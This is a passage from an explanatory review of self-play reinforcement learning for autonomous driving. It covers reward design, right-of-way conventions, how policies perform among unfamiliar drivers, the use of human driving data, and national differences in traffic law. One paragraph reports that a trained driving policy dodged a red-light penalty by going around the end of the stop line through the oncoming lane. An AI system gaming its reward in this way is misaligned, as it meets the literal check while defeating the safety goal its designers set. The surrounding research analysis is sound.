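The Tartu researchers took most of their reward design from Gigaflow, a much larger self-play system. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained Gigaflow's policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, with up to 150 road users in each world. They drew each driver's basic collision penalty at random between 0 and 3 points, and added 0.1 points for every metre per second of speed. They wanted a population of drivers that ranged "from very aggressive to very conservative".

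The main text of their paper lists penalties for running "red lights or stop signs", but the appendix, which defines each part of the reward, mentions only a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light. Sisask and colleagues noticed the conflict and were not sure which version was right.

The stop-sign violation rates on three CARLA benchmarks give a hint.

| Policy | CARLA testing routes | LAV | Longest6 |
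| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tartu, network with memory | 0.55 | 1.91 | 0.46 |
| Tartu, Transformer | 0.73 | 2.13 | 0.64 |
| Gigaflow | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Gigaflow's policy was about ten times as large and had trained on versions of CARLA's own maps, so it should generally drive better there. But better driving alone would not make it stop at an empty junction, where stopping only loses time. Its near-perfect record suggests it had some incentive to stop at signs. Training may have included the penalty from the main text, or the test software may have shown the policy stop signs as red lights.

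Under either account, the reward covers stopping but not who goes next. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction in their more recent simulator, where a car at a stop sign must stay below a set speed for a certain time before the line clears. Two cars that have both done this still need a way to decide which leaves first.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not report how often cars yielded to others with priority. They describe cars handling busy roundabouts and junctions without signals. They switched off every traffic light in a fifth of the training episodes, so the cars had plenty of practice. In one test, three streams of traffic had to merge into one without lights. Early in training, only the cars turning right got through, but by the end all the cars did so reliably. The test scored whether each car got through, but not in what order.

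A car loses little reward by waiting. Moving cars receive a tiny time penalty, which the designers switched off for stationary cars so that they would wait more patiently at lights and junctions. A waiting car still forgoes a small reward for moving, worth 0.025 points over ten seconds, and reaches its goal later. Both losses are small compared with the collision penalty of up to 3 points plus the addition for speed. This favours waiting for all cautious drivers, whether or not they have priority.

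Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tried to prevent the dependence on cooperation that appeared in Tartu. They wanted a defensive driver that stays safe even when others do not help, so they made up to 5% of the cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The other drivers could not predict either behavior. In the invented junction, such cars would keep q below 1, so slowing down to look could still be worthwhile.

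### Why a clean record among copies does not show knowledge of the law

In a test of Gigaflow's policy, copies of the policy drove all 50 cars in each world, with the reward weights set for safety. On average, a car drove more than 3 million kilometres before it hit something or left the road. This is strong evidence that the copies could coordinate, but it leaves open whether they did so by the rules human drivers use.

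A collision count can't distinguish a policy that follows right-of-way law from one that reverses it, making main-road cars always wait for side-road cars. Among its own copies, the reversed policy could drive for just as long without a crash, because a crash depends on whether the two drivers make compatible choices about who goes first, and the law is only one way to make those choices compatible. The Tartu scenes come close to a real example, with no collisions in 63 conflicts even though the car without priority went first in more than half of them.

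Tests among other kinds of drivers are better evidence of safety. In 44,097 Waymax scenes where programmed cars surrounded Gigaflow's policy, it had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of them to be avoidable and its own fault. But a policy could also cause few collisions by keeping out of everyone's way. To show that it knows the rule, researchers would have to change who has priority while keeping the cars' positions and speeds the same, and see whether the cars then go in a different order. In Tartu, the policy failed a simple version of this test, in which researchers hid the stop lines.

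Even when the reward includes a traffic rule, the driver may learn something narrower than the law. The Tartu simulator penalized cars for crossing a line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the end of the line through the oncoming lane.

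Sisask and colleagues do not yet have a penalty to try for failing to yield. They write that they have found no general algorithm for determining whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line. Zhang and colleagues' compliance reward shows that this can be done for one junction with known priorities, but a city map contains many kinds of junction. Sisask and colleagues therefore suggest combining self-play with recorded human driving, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, so that the policy can learn from people the yielding behaviour that nobody has managed to write into its reward.

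## What happens when a policy meets drivers with other conventions?

Copies of one policy can settle on any workable order for crossing a junction, but a car on a real road has to fit in with drivers who already have their own conventions. Researchers have studied this mismatch by moving a trained policy into a group with a different convention, placing it among recordings of human drivers, and surrounding it with cars that make less room than those it trained with. Most of this evidence applies to right of way only by analogy, because the tests rarely record who had priority.

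### Two groups that cannot mix

Two conventions π and π′ are incompatible, as Lerer and Peysakhovich use the word, if some driver could do better by changing its own policy in the following mixture:

$$(\pi_i,\ \pi'_{-i})$$

Here driver i follows the first convention and all the others, written −i, follow the second.

In the earlier two-driver game, the conventions "main road first" and "side road first" are incompatible. If a main-road driver who follows the first meets a side-road driver who follows the second, both go and each loses 3 points. If they swap roads but keep their conventions, both wait and earn nothing.

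Self-play doesn't guarantee that a driving policy will work with drivers it never trained with, because a good policy for one group of drivers may be a bad one for another. Self-play does offer a guarantee in games such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Once it has fully converged in such a game, no opponent can exploit the resulting strategy, even one it never trained against.

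Lerer and Peysakhovich showed this in a simple traffic game with ten agents on a grid. Each agent could move in four directions or stand still, and it observed only where its goal was and which agents were nearby. It gained 1 point for reaching its goal and then received a new goal. It lost 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The researchers raised the collision penalty gradually over the first half of the 800,000 training episodes, because otherwise the agents could get stuck never moving.

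The researchers repeated the training 20 times. The agents learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others. The rules and rewards were the same every time, so the difference must have come from chance during training. An agent earned high rewards among the agents it had trained with, but lower rewards when the researchers put it among nine agents that kept to the other side.

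This experiment tests which side of the road a policy drives on, not who has priority at junctions. In both cases, the reward leaves the choice open and any consistent choice works. But keeping to one side requires everyone to do the same thing, whereas right of way requires one driver to yield and the other to go, so each has to work out its role. A policy could therefore adopt the local side of the road perfectly and still misjudge who goes first.

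### Choosing a convention with 20 observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained agents for a group they would join later. They collected a few state-action pairs from that group, each recording a situation and what an agent did in it. Training then maximized a combined objective:

$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log \pi_i(a\mid s)$$

J is the usual expected reward from self-play. D contains the observed pairs for agent i, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses the observed action a in situation s. The weight λ, which was 1 in these experiments, sets how much the observations count. The objective falls most steeply when the policy almost never does what the group does, because the logarithm is 0 if the policy always chooses the observed action, about −0.7 if it does so half the time, and −4.6 if it does so once in a hundred times.

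Twenty observed pairs, two for each agent, were enough for the agents to learn to drive on the group's side of the road. Agents that only learned to copy the 20 pairs, without self-play, drove poorly. Agents trained with both learned to drive through self-play and needed the observations only to choose between two conventions.

A little data could also change which convention cars learn at a junction. In the earlier self-play example, the cars would learn the lawful order instead of the reverse if observations of lawful driving raised the initial rate at which main-road cars go from just 45% to 60%. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a more general result for two-player games in which a player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely its partner follows it. Beginning training from the observed actions never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the observed convention,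 and the right observation enlarges it. The proof covers a simpler learning method than the neural networks in the traffic game.

The extra term can also lead to an outcome that nobody wants. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. If the data force one player always to choose A, the other four can still settle on B, and the first player then matches nobody. A designer can avoid this by reducing λ to zero during training, although keeping it constant caused no obvious trouble in these experiments.

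Learning the conventions at junctions would probably take more than 20 observations. The grid game had only two conventions, so evidence about one encounter also showed how the others would go. In Tartu, the car without priority went first in some scenes and waited in others. If ten kinds of conflict can each be resolved in two ways, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and watching drivers at a roundabout may reveal little about how they behave at a narrow side street.

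Observations can also lead to a convention that self-play would hardly ever find. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this with a hunting game in which two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Self-play never produced joint hunting, because hunting earns no points while the partner is still bad at it. Training often produced it when it included a moderate number of observations of a hunting partner. An all-way stop might be similar, since stopping and waiting for one's turn is worthwhile only if other drivers also keep to the order.

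Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, try to use even less data. They point out that a French driver in England learns to keep left by seeing where the other cars are, without knowing what each driver saw. Their method therefore supplements self-play with actions, without the situations that led to them. A second network learns to distinguish these actions from the policy's, and the policy learns to choose actions that the network misclassifies. Their experiments cover communication, image encoding and a coordination game, but not traffic.

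This kind of data is better for learning which side of the road to drive on than for learning who has right of way. Tucker and colleagues note that their method may fail to distinguish two policies that produce the same overall mix of actions. "Main road first" and "side road first" can produce the same mix, because one driver goes and one waits in either case. To learn a junction rule, a policy needs data that shows which driver waited for which.

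### Half an hour of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* applies a similar idea to real driving. Cornelisse and colleagues took road layouts, starting positions and destinations from nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company. In self-play, a car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It got no reward for obeying traffic rules.

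The researchers first trained a separate network to predict what a human driver would do. The smallest effective version learned from 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. They then froze this network and trained the driving policy from scratch by self-play, for 20 billion steps or about 63 years of simulated driving. A penalty pulled the policy towards the human model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\right]$$

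Training minimizes this total. The first term is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the policy's rewards rise. The sum in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. τ is the human model's probability for each action, π is the policy's, and o is what the car observes. The weight λ was 0.075.

Suppose the human model slows down at a certain junction with probability 0.8 and keeps going with probability 0.2. If the policy slows with probability 0.7, the divergence is only 0.03. It rises to 0.83 if the policy slows with probability 0.2, and to 3.19 at a probability of 0.01. The penalty is mild for small differences and severe when the policy almost never does what people usually do. It also applies in every situation the policy reaches during training, while Lerer and Peysakhovich's extra term applies only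 to the observed situations.

By itself, the 30-minute version of the human model finished only 37% of test scenes without colliding or leaving the road, while the policy trained with it finished 97%.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes. The policy drove Waymo's car, and every other road user followed its recorded path.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Finished safely |
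| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made no clear further difference. But the share of scenes finished safely hardly changed, because the policy left the road more often and collisions that did not count as its fault rose from 0.6% of scenes to 1.3%.

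The remaining at-fault collisions were milder. The researchers estimated how much each impact would change the speed of the policy's car, which is a good predictor of injury. The share of these collisions that changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour was 23.3% without human data and 2.0% with it, or about one collision in the whole test. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second.

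The policy with human data also took longer to arrive, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Reinforcement learning normally discourages delay by discounting later rewards. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, arriving after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.68 points, while arriving after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.53. The pull towards human behaviour offset part of this incentive to hurry. The policy's position along the route was also closer to the human driver's, with the average error falling from 13.3 to 5.6 metres.

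Cornelisse and colleagues describe the slower policy as more considerate. In their videos, it follows at a greater distance, avoids cutting in and yields at junctions, while the policy without human data drives through narrow gaps. They did not measure how often either policy yielded or which gaps it accepted. The longer driving time doesn't prove that the slower policy yields more, because a car that drives more slowly everywhere also arrives later.

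The policy also had little information to learn a legal rule from. It observed its own state, up to 31 nearby road users, and the lanes, lines and edges of the road, but no signs, signals or priority flag. It could therefore learn from human data to yield in response to positions, speeds and the shape of the junction, but it could not tell a priority road from an identical-looking road with a "Give way" sign.

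### What recorded traffic can test

A recorded car never reacts to the policy's car, but it did react to the human driver whom the policy replaces. Suppose car B stopped at a junction to let the Waymo car pass and then drove on. If the policy enters when the human did, B is still stopped. If the policy hesitates for three seconds, B sets off at its recorded time and the two may collide, although a real driver would have noticed that the junction was still occupied.

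The opposite mistake has a similar effect. If the human driver waited for B and the policy goes first, B keeps coming and may hit it, even if a real driver would have had time to brake. Recorded traffic therefore rewards a policy for going when the human went and waiting when the human waited. This has some bearing on right of way, unlike Capasso's test, which added a lowest-priority car that wasn't in the original recordings. But the recordings can't show whether other drivers would give way to the policy if it asserted its priority, or how they would respond if it took somebody else's turn.

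The count of at-fault collisions can't fill this gap because Cornelisse and colleagues define fault geometrically. They count a collision as the policy's fault if the other vehicle is in front of the policy's car and the policy's car is moving towards it. This sensibly excludes collisions in which a recorded car hits the policy's car from behind. But it also excludes many in which the policy pulls out in front of a car with priority and is hit in the door. A court would probably blame the policy's car for such a crash, so the fall from 2.1% to 0.7% doesn't necessarily mean fewer right-of-way violations.

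The benefit of human data was also less clear when the other cars could react. The researchers selected 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed many others, and tested each policy with recorded traffic and with cars that reacted according to the Intelligent Driver Model. In recorded traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 4.9% without human data to 2.6% with 30 minutes of it and 2.8% with three hours. Among reacting cars, they fell from 3.8% to 2.8% with 30 minutes, but only to 3.6% with three hours. Each figure has a statistical uncertainty of about 0.4 percentage points, so among reacting cars the three-hour policy was not clearly better than the policy without human data.

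In another test, the researchers trained policies among recorded cars instead of copies. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, a lower rate than any self-play policy achieved, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes where copies drove the other cars. Both kinds of policy did best in the kind of traffic they were trained in.

Human data probably also reflects the driving habits of the place where it was recorded. The Waymo recordings come from six US cities (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*), and the human model learned only from the expert drivers of Waymo's own cars. It may have learned how such drivers take turns at an all-way stop, but it had little chance to learn how drivers behave in a European town with priority to the right. Nobody has tested this by training with data from one country and measuring who gives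 way in another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by running self-play on maps of it, which show the local roads but not whether local drivers stop when they should.

### The same policy in seven kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues most directly measured what happens when a self-play policy meets drivers it did not train with. They trained a policy for 100 billion steps with rewards only for reaching its destination and avoiding collisions and road edges. They then tested it in 1,000 scenes selected for dense interaction, including merges and unprotected turns, and varied what controlled the other cars.

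| Other cars | At-fault collisions | Reached the destination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive self-play policy | 3.6% | 79.3% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Network that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Normal self-play policy | 5.0% | 73.7% |
| Cautious self-play policy | 5.1% | 69.6% |
| Recorded human paths | 21.2% | 63.7% |

In every unfamiliar kind of traffic, the policy's collision rate was at least seven times its rate among copies of itself. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, which were easier, the rate rose from 0.3% among copies to 1.4% among cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model and 9.5% among cars following recorded paths. The recorded cars are an extreme case because they do nothing to avoid a crash.

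More training did not close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved at different stages of training. Its collision rate stayed close to zero among copies of itself and remained about ten times as high with the Intelligent Driver Model, so the policy evidently learned little about other drivers from extra practice with copies. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap.

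The aggressive, normal and cautious cars in the table all used the same network with different reward weights. The aggressive version had a tenth of the cautious version's basic collision penalty and a much higher speed limit. The policy had slightly more collisions among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones, and the difference was larger in the random scenes, at 3.3% against 0.9%. Some of the cautious cars behaved very oddly. One stood at the entrance to a junction for the whole scene, and another reversed to make room for an aggressive car. A polite driver can therefore still be hard to coordinate with if it gives way in unfamiliar ways.

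At-fault crashes also caused only a minority of the failures in cautious traffic. The policy missed its destination in 30.4% of those scenes, with at-fault collisions and leaving the road accounting for 7.4 percentage points. In the other 23%, it ran out of time or had a collision that was not counted as its fault, compared with about 2% of scenes when it drove among copies of itself. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, similarly found that running out of time accounts for most of the failures that remain after thorough self-play training, because the car keeps giving way or gets stuck in a deadlock. They studied a different policy, but a mismatch in conventions can evidently leave a car waiting as well as make it crash.

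These results fit the idea that the Tartu policies rely on other vehicles to cooperate, but they don't isolate the effect of right of way. The simulator had no stop signs or traffic lights, and the researchers did not record who had priority. Their definition of fault also excludes most side-on collisions unless the policy's car was changing lanes, so it can miss the typical crash after a driver fails to give way.

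### Merging when nobody makes room

A driver merging from a ramp normally has to give way to traffic already in the lane, but drivers in the lane often slow down to let someone in. A policy can learn to rely on them slowing down.

*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) gives each simulated driver in the main lane a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. At 0, the driver ignores the merging car. At 0.5, the driver reacts only if the merging car will reach the merge point in at most half the time the driver needs. At 1, the driver always cooperates. A merging policy can therefore receive the same initial observations from two lanes of traffic that require different decisions.

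Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested a merging policy with drivers who made room and drivers who did not. One car had to join a lane from a ramp, with four lane cars ahead of it and four behind. All nine learned together and shared one network. Each car's input included whether it was on the ramp or in the lane, so the network could learn a different role for each. The reward favoured neither role, penalizing the ramp car and a lane car equally if they were due at the merge point at nearly the same time.

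The researchers also trained a second policy alone, among cars that used the Intelligent Driver Model. They tested both policies in 500 scenes with three kinds of traffic and averaged the results over five training runs.

| How the merging policy learned | Collisions with jointly trained cars | Collisions with the Intelligent Driver Model | Collisions with cars at constant speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
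| Together with the other cars | 0 | 0 | 15.4 of 500 |
| Alone, among rule-based cars | 0 | 0 | 15.6 of 500 |

Neither policy crashed among drivers who reacted to it, but both crashed in about 3% of scenes among drivers who didn't. Learning with copies was therefore no worse than learning with programmed cars. Both policies had trained only among cars that responded to them.

Some of these crashes may have been unavoidable. The constant-speed cars never braked, so one of them could run into the back of a car that had merged with plenty of room. Yan and Liu counted every collision involving the merging car, without assigning fault. They also tested both policies on 100 merges from recordings of a California motorway. The jointly trained policy had no collisions there, while the other averaged 3.6. By the usual rule of thumb, having no collisions in 100 merges is still consistent with a true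 crash rate of up to 3%.

The constant-speed merge comes closest of these tests to addressing the question raised by the 2019 experiment. In this test, a policy without priority had trained among drivers who made room for it and was then tested among drivers who kept going. Yan and Liu did not run the opposite test, in which a car with priority meets drivers who unexpectedly wait for it. Results from a merge also may not apply to a crossing where either driver can stop at a line.

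The crash rate was far below the 80% calculated for the bold policy at the invented junction, where only one car in five gave way. The bold policy had to commit to an action before it could detect what the other car would do, whereas Yan and Liu's jointly trained policy could keep adjusting its speed. Its average speed fell from 11.0 metres per second among jointly trained cars to 1.8 among cars that held a constant speed.

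## How do real right-of-way rules and habits differ?

Yan and Liu's constant-speed drivers were artificial, but real places also differ in who stops for whom. They can have different laws, different signs under the same law, or drivers who obey the same laws and signs to different degrees. An engineer can look up the law and map the signs, but someone has to observe the junction to measure how often drivers obey.

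### Different laws

The *Convention on Road Traffic* makes several exceptions to priority to the right. A driver coming out of a dirt track or private property gives way to traffic from both sides, and everyone gives way to trams. Drivers must also approach every junction slowly enough to stop for vehicles with right of way. Austria's *Straßenverkehrsordnung 1960* (June 2024 version) follows the same pattern, and trams go first even when they come from the left. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) mention in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* that drivers in Austria who give up their right of way must signal this.

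In Sweden, the rule applies regardless of road size, according to the driving-theory site ikorkort.nu. A wide, busier street has no priority over a small lane unless a sign gives it priority.

States set most traffic law in the United States. Under Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code (2024), a driver approaching an unmarked junction yields to any vehicle that has already entered it from another road. The driver on the left yields to the driver on the right only when both enter at the same time. The California DMV handbook explains this to learners in terms of who arrives first, and the same order applies at an all-way stop once the drivers have stopped.

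Suppose the ego vehicle reaches an unmarked crossroads one second before a car from its right. In Austria the ego vehicle has to wait, because going would force the other driver to brake hard. In California the other driver yields, because the ego vehicle has already entered the crossroads. If the other car instead comes from the left and arrives one second before the ego vehicle, it must wait in Austria but goes first in California. A policy that had learned the Austrian order would be too hesitant in the first case in California and too assertive in the second, so its average level of caution could look about right.

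The two laws also conflict at T-junctions. In California, if two cars arrive together, the driver on the road that ends yields to the driver on the through road. The Vienna convention treats a T-junction as an ordinary intersection, so priority to the right applies and a driver on the through road must yield to a car from a side road on the right.

In Britain, by contrast, nobody has priority at an unmarked crossroads, and drivers should slow down and be prepared to stop, as the motoring organisation RAC explains in *Unmarked crossroads*. Drivers therefore have to judge from the scene who goes first. Smart Driving, a site for British driving instructors, notes that traffic levels, road width and other drivers' actions often make it obvious which road is the through road, but it still advises instructors to teach pupils never to assume priority. In Britain, a policy trained with priority to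 the right would drive out in front of cars from its left, whose drivers have no particular duty to stop.

Even a complete set of right-of-way rules can leave three cars all waiting for each other. The Swedish site korkortonline.se gives an example in *Priority rules*. One car is going straight on, an oncoming car is turning left, and a third car comes from the first car's right. The turning car must give way to the first car, the first to the third, and the third to the turning car.

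Roundabouts need a different rule in countries with priority to the right. Where traffic drives on the right, cars already on the roundabout approach an entering driver from the left, so under priority to the right they would have to stop inside the circle for each new arrival. Sweden exempts roundabouts from the rule. A policy trained only at ordinary Swedish junctions would enter a roundabout in front of circulating cars, then brake on it for cars waiting to enter.

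Drivers in Britain and the Australian state of Queensland keep left, so traffic on a roundabout comes from the right. The British rule, in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, is to give priority to traffic approaching from the right unless signs, markings or lights direct otherwise. The Queensland Government instructs drivers to give way to any vehicle already on the roundabout, on their left or right. The two rules usually give priority to the same car, but only the British wording covers a car on the right that is still approaching its own entry. At a small roundabout, a policy trained on the British rule might wait for a car that has no priority in Queensland.

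Right-of-way rules in one place can also change over time. Britain revised the Highway Code on 29 January 2022 to introduce a hierarchy of road users. Under the current rule 170, a turning driver should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross the side road as well as those already crossing. A simulator built on the older code would train a policy to be too assertive at such corners.

### The same law with different signs

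A driver can meet three different orders of priority at the same junction. Under the Vienna convention, traffic lights take precedence over priority signs, and signs take precedence over the general rules. Suppose a side road has both a traffic light and a "Give way" sign. While the lights work, they decide who goes. If they fail, drivers on the side road give way to traffic from both sides, and if the sign is also missing, priority to the right applies. In Britain, drivers treat a junction with failed lights as an unmarked one, where nobody has priority. The lanes, cars and speeds may be the same in each case, so a policy that observes only those cannot determine which order applies.

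A field study shows how much signs can change behaviour. *Road Safety Differences Between Priority-Controlled Intersections and Right-Hand Priority Intersections* (De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues, 2013) compared two four-way junctions in residential areas of the Belgian province of Limburg. Both had a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, roads of equal width, and about nine times as much traffic on one road as on the other. One junction had yield signs on the quieter road, while the other had no signs, so drivers had to yield to traffic from the right.

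An observer spent 30 hours at each junction and recorded every encounter in which two cars arrived close enough together to influence each other. Drivers broke the priority rule in 15 of 182 encounters (8%) at the junction with signs and in 54 of 201 (27%) at the other.

Better compliance does not necessarily reduce crashes by much. De Ceunynck and colleagues cite an overview of 14 studies in which replacing priority to the right with signs reduced injury crashes by about 3%, with a confidence interval from a 9% reduction to a 3% increase. One reason is that drivers on a priority road go faster, and they may also pay less attention to the side roads. At the Belgian junction with yield signs, 85% of main-road drivers looked neither left nor right, compared with 53% of drivers on the busy road at the junction without signs. Drivers seem to stop checking for other cars when they can count on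 them to yield, and a similar thing happens with a policy trained among cars that obey the rules.

### The same law with different compliance

At the junction without signs, drivers violated priority in 27% of encounters, and most of the violators were on the busy road. The study's counts imply that when the car on the quiet road had priority, the driver on the busy road went first anyway in 46 of 115 encounters (40%). When the busy road had priority, the driver on the quiet road went first in only 8 of 86 (9%). Drivers treated the busy road as the main road, although the two were legally equal. On the quiet road, 89% of drivers slowed or stopped as they reached the junction, while 53% of those on the busy road kept their speed.

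Arrival order mattered too. At the junction with signs, the odds of a violation (violations divided by lawful encounters) were 4.6 times as high when the side-road car arrived first. At the other junction, they were about 3.3 times as high when the car without priority arrived first. Belgian drivers were partly following "first come, first served", which is close to the written law in California. Drivers without priority were also more likely to take the other driver's turn if they kept a steady speed, and much less likely to if they stopped completely.

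The observer watched only two junctions, in dry weather and daylight, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But the pattern fits older research that De Ceunynck and colleagues cite. Helmers and Åberg found that drivers break the right-hand rule most often when the car on the right comes from a smaller connecting road. Johannessen found that 75% of drivers obeyed the rule at four-way junctions and 56% at three-way ones.

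Swedish drivers describe similar habits. For *Driver behaviour in intersections* (2005), Björklund and Åberg asked 1,276 drivers how often they would yield in ten imaginary encounters at junctions. They told the drivers that neither road was a major road, so the correct answer was always to yield to a car from the right. The other car's direction, the width of the roads and the other driver's behaviour were all important influences on the answers. One group of drivers said they rarely yielded, another said they always did, a third mostly followed the right-hand rule, and a fourth gave answers that varied from junction to junction.

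Drivers may not behave the way they say they do. Björklund included a small field study in her thesis, *Driver Interaction* (2005), partly to check such reports. She concluded that drivers rely on both formal rules and informal ones based on road design and each other's behaviour.

Drivers often obey even less when the other person is on foot or on a bicycle:

- In Sweden, 30% of drivers did not yield to cyclists at bicycle crossings with yield signs and markings, according to preliminary results in *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings*. The study covered 25 crossings for six hours each.
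- At a zebra crossing without lights, *The Role of Compliance in Heterogeneous Interacting Agents* (2017) recorded drivers who failed to give way in 48% of crossings. There were no accidents, because the pedestrians let the cars go.
- In Milwaukee, only 16% of 364 drivers yielded to pedestrians as the law required, at 20 intersections without lights or stop signs, as Streetsblog USA reported in *Most Milwaukee drivers don't yield to pedestrians at crosswalks* (2018). At four of the busier sites, none did, according to the Wisconsin DOT.

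The self-play policy from Tartu stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of test scenes. That is poor by legal standards, but drivers in Milwaukee did worse in a different test.

Such rates would be hard to correct for local conditions with a simple formula. In Milwaukee, drivers yielded more on roads with less traffic, but at the zebra crossing, heavier traffic went with fewer violations. These results can both be true because the first compares different streets and the second compares different minutes at one crossing.

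Drivers may also become less likely to obey priority as they wait. *Drivers' skills and behavior vs. traffic at intersections* (2021) describes a simulation with drivers who obey priority and drivers who ignore it. The rule-breakers force obedient drivers to give way, and when two rule-breakers meet, both may enter the intersection at once. In the simulation, more drivers stop obeying when traffic is dense and waits are long. If real drivers do the same, q at a single junction will differ between eight in the morning and noon.

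Cities under one national law can also differ. For *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) filmed six junctions with traffic lights in four Chinese cities. They describe frequent violations at the Tianjin site, and pedestrians and cyclists in Xi'an who often cut across the path of other traffic. They also counted encounters in which two road users came within three seconds of colliding or of occupying the same spot. There were about 1,450 an hour, compared with 160 in inD, the German recordings in which Capasso and colleagues tested their policy. Part of the difference arises because the Chinese junctions were busier, but the rate per road user was still about 4.5 times as high. A good result in the German recordings is therefore weak evidence of how a policy would cope at these junctions.

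The table compares pairs of places from the ego vehicle's perspective. Its last column is an inference from the rules and rates, since nobody has tested a policy on these pairs.

| Difference | Situation | Who yields in A | Who yields in B | Policy trained in A, driving in B (inference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Unmarked crossroads, ego vehicle arrives just before a car from its right | Austria: ego vehicle | California: other car | Too hesitant |
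| Law | Unmarked crossroads, car from the left arrives just before the ego vehicle | Austria: other car | California: ego vehicle | Too forward |
| Law | Unmarked T-junction, ego vehicle on the through road, car from a side road on its right arrives at the same time | Sweden: ego vehicle | California: other car | Too hesitant |
| Law | Unmarked crossroads, car from the left | Austria: other car | Britain: no fixed order | Too forward |
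| Law | Small roundabout, car on the right still approaching its entry | Britain: ego vehicle | Queensland: no duty until one car is on the roundabout | Slightly too hesitant |
| Signs | Ego vehicle on the busy road, car from the quiet road on its right | Belgium, no signs: ego vehicle | Belgium, yield signs on the quiet road: other car | Too hesitant |
| Compliance | Ego vehicle on the quiet road, car from the busy road on its left | Obedient simulator: other car, always | Belgium, no signs: other car, 60% of the time | Too forward |
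| Compliance | Ego vehicle on the busy road, car from the quiet road on its right | Obedient simulator: ego vehicle, always | Belgium, no signs: busy-road driver, 60% of the time | Too hesitant |

### Why a perfectly obedient simulator can mislead at home

The last two rows describe the same 115 Belgian encounters, each from a different driver's perspective. Suppose an engineer rebuilds that junction in SUMO with the setting "right_before_left", which matches Belgian law, and trains a policy there. Every simulated car obeys the rule. On the quiet road, the policy learns to go whenever the other car comes from the left, because that car always stops.

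At the real junction, traffic stopped only 60% of the time. With q at 0.6 and the points from the invented ten-step junction, going is worth 4.8, waiting 6, and slowing down to look 7.8. The policy learned to go, the worst of the three, because it trained in obedient traffic.

On the busy road, the policy learns to give way to every car from the right. This is lawful, but many drivers on the quiet road seem to expect to wait. If one of them and the ego vehicle both stop, both may keep waiting. The driver behind the ego vehicle may also be surprised when it brakes at a junction where local drivers usually continue.

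The 60% is probably too low an estimate of q, because q assumes that the ego vehicle keeps coming. Violations at this junction were most likely when the driver with priority had come to a full stop, so some of the drivers counted as breaking the rule may have accepted an offer to go first. De Ceunynck and colleagues also cite Björklund and Åberg's finding that drivers say they yield more often to someone who keeps their speed than to someone who slows down. The study doesn't establish whether q is above the 90% needed to make looking unnecessary.

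In Sarkar and colleagues' terms, a driver with right of way can claim it or relinquish it, and a driver without it can wait or violate it. Either driver may or may not respond to what the other does next. In the highway-env simulator, a car with priority never relinquishes it to be polite. A policy trained on the minor road there therefore has no experience of a driver who stops to let it in, and may keep waiting while that driver waits too.

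Violations can also look the same at first but require opposite reactions. One driver edges out of a side street and stops again when the car on the main road keeps coming, while another edges out and continues. If the car on the main road brakes at once, it gives up its right of way unnecessarily to the first driver, but if it keeps going, it crashes into the second. A simulator in which every driver obeys the rules includes neither case.

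Drivers don't always follow other traffic rules either. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded traffic with speed limits and safe-distance rules, and found that drivers often exceeded the speed limits. If no simulated car ever speeds, the policy gets no practice with cars that approach above the limit.

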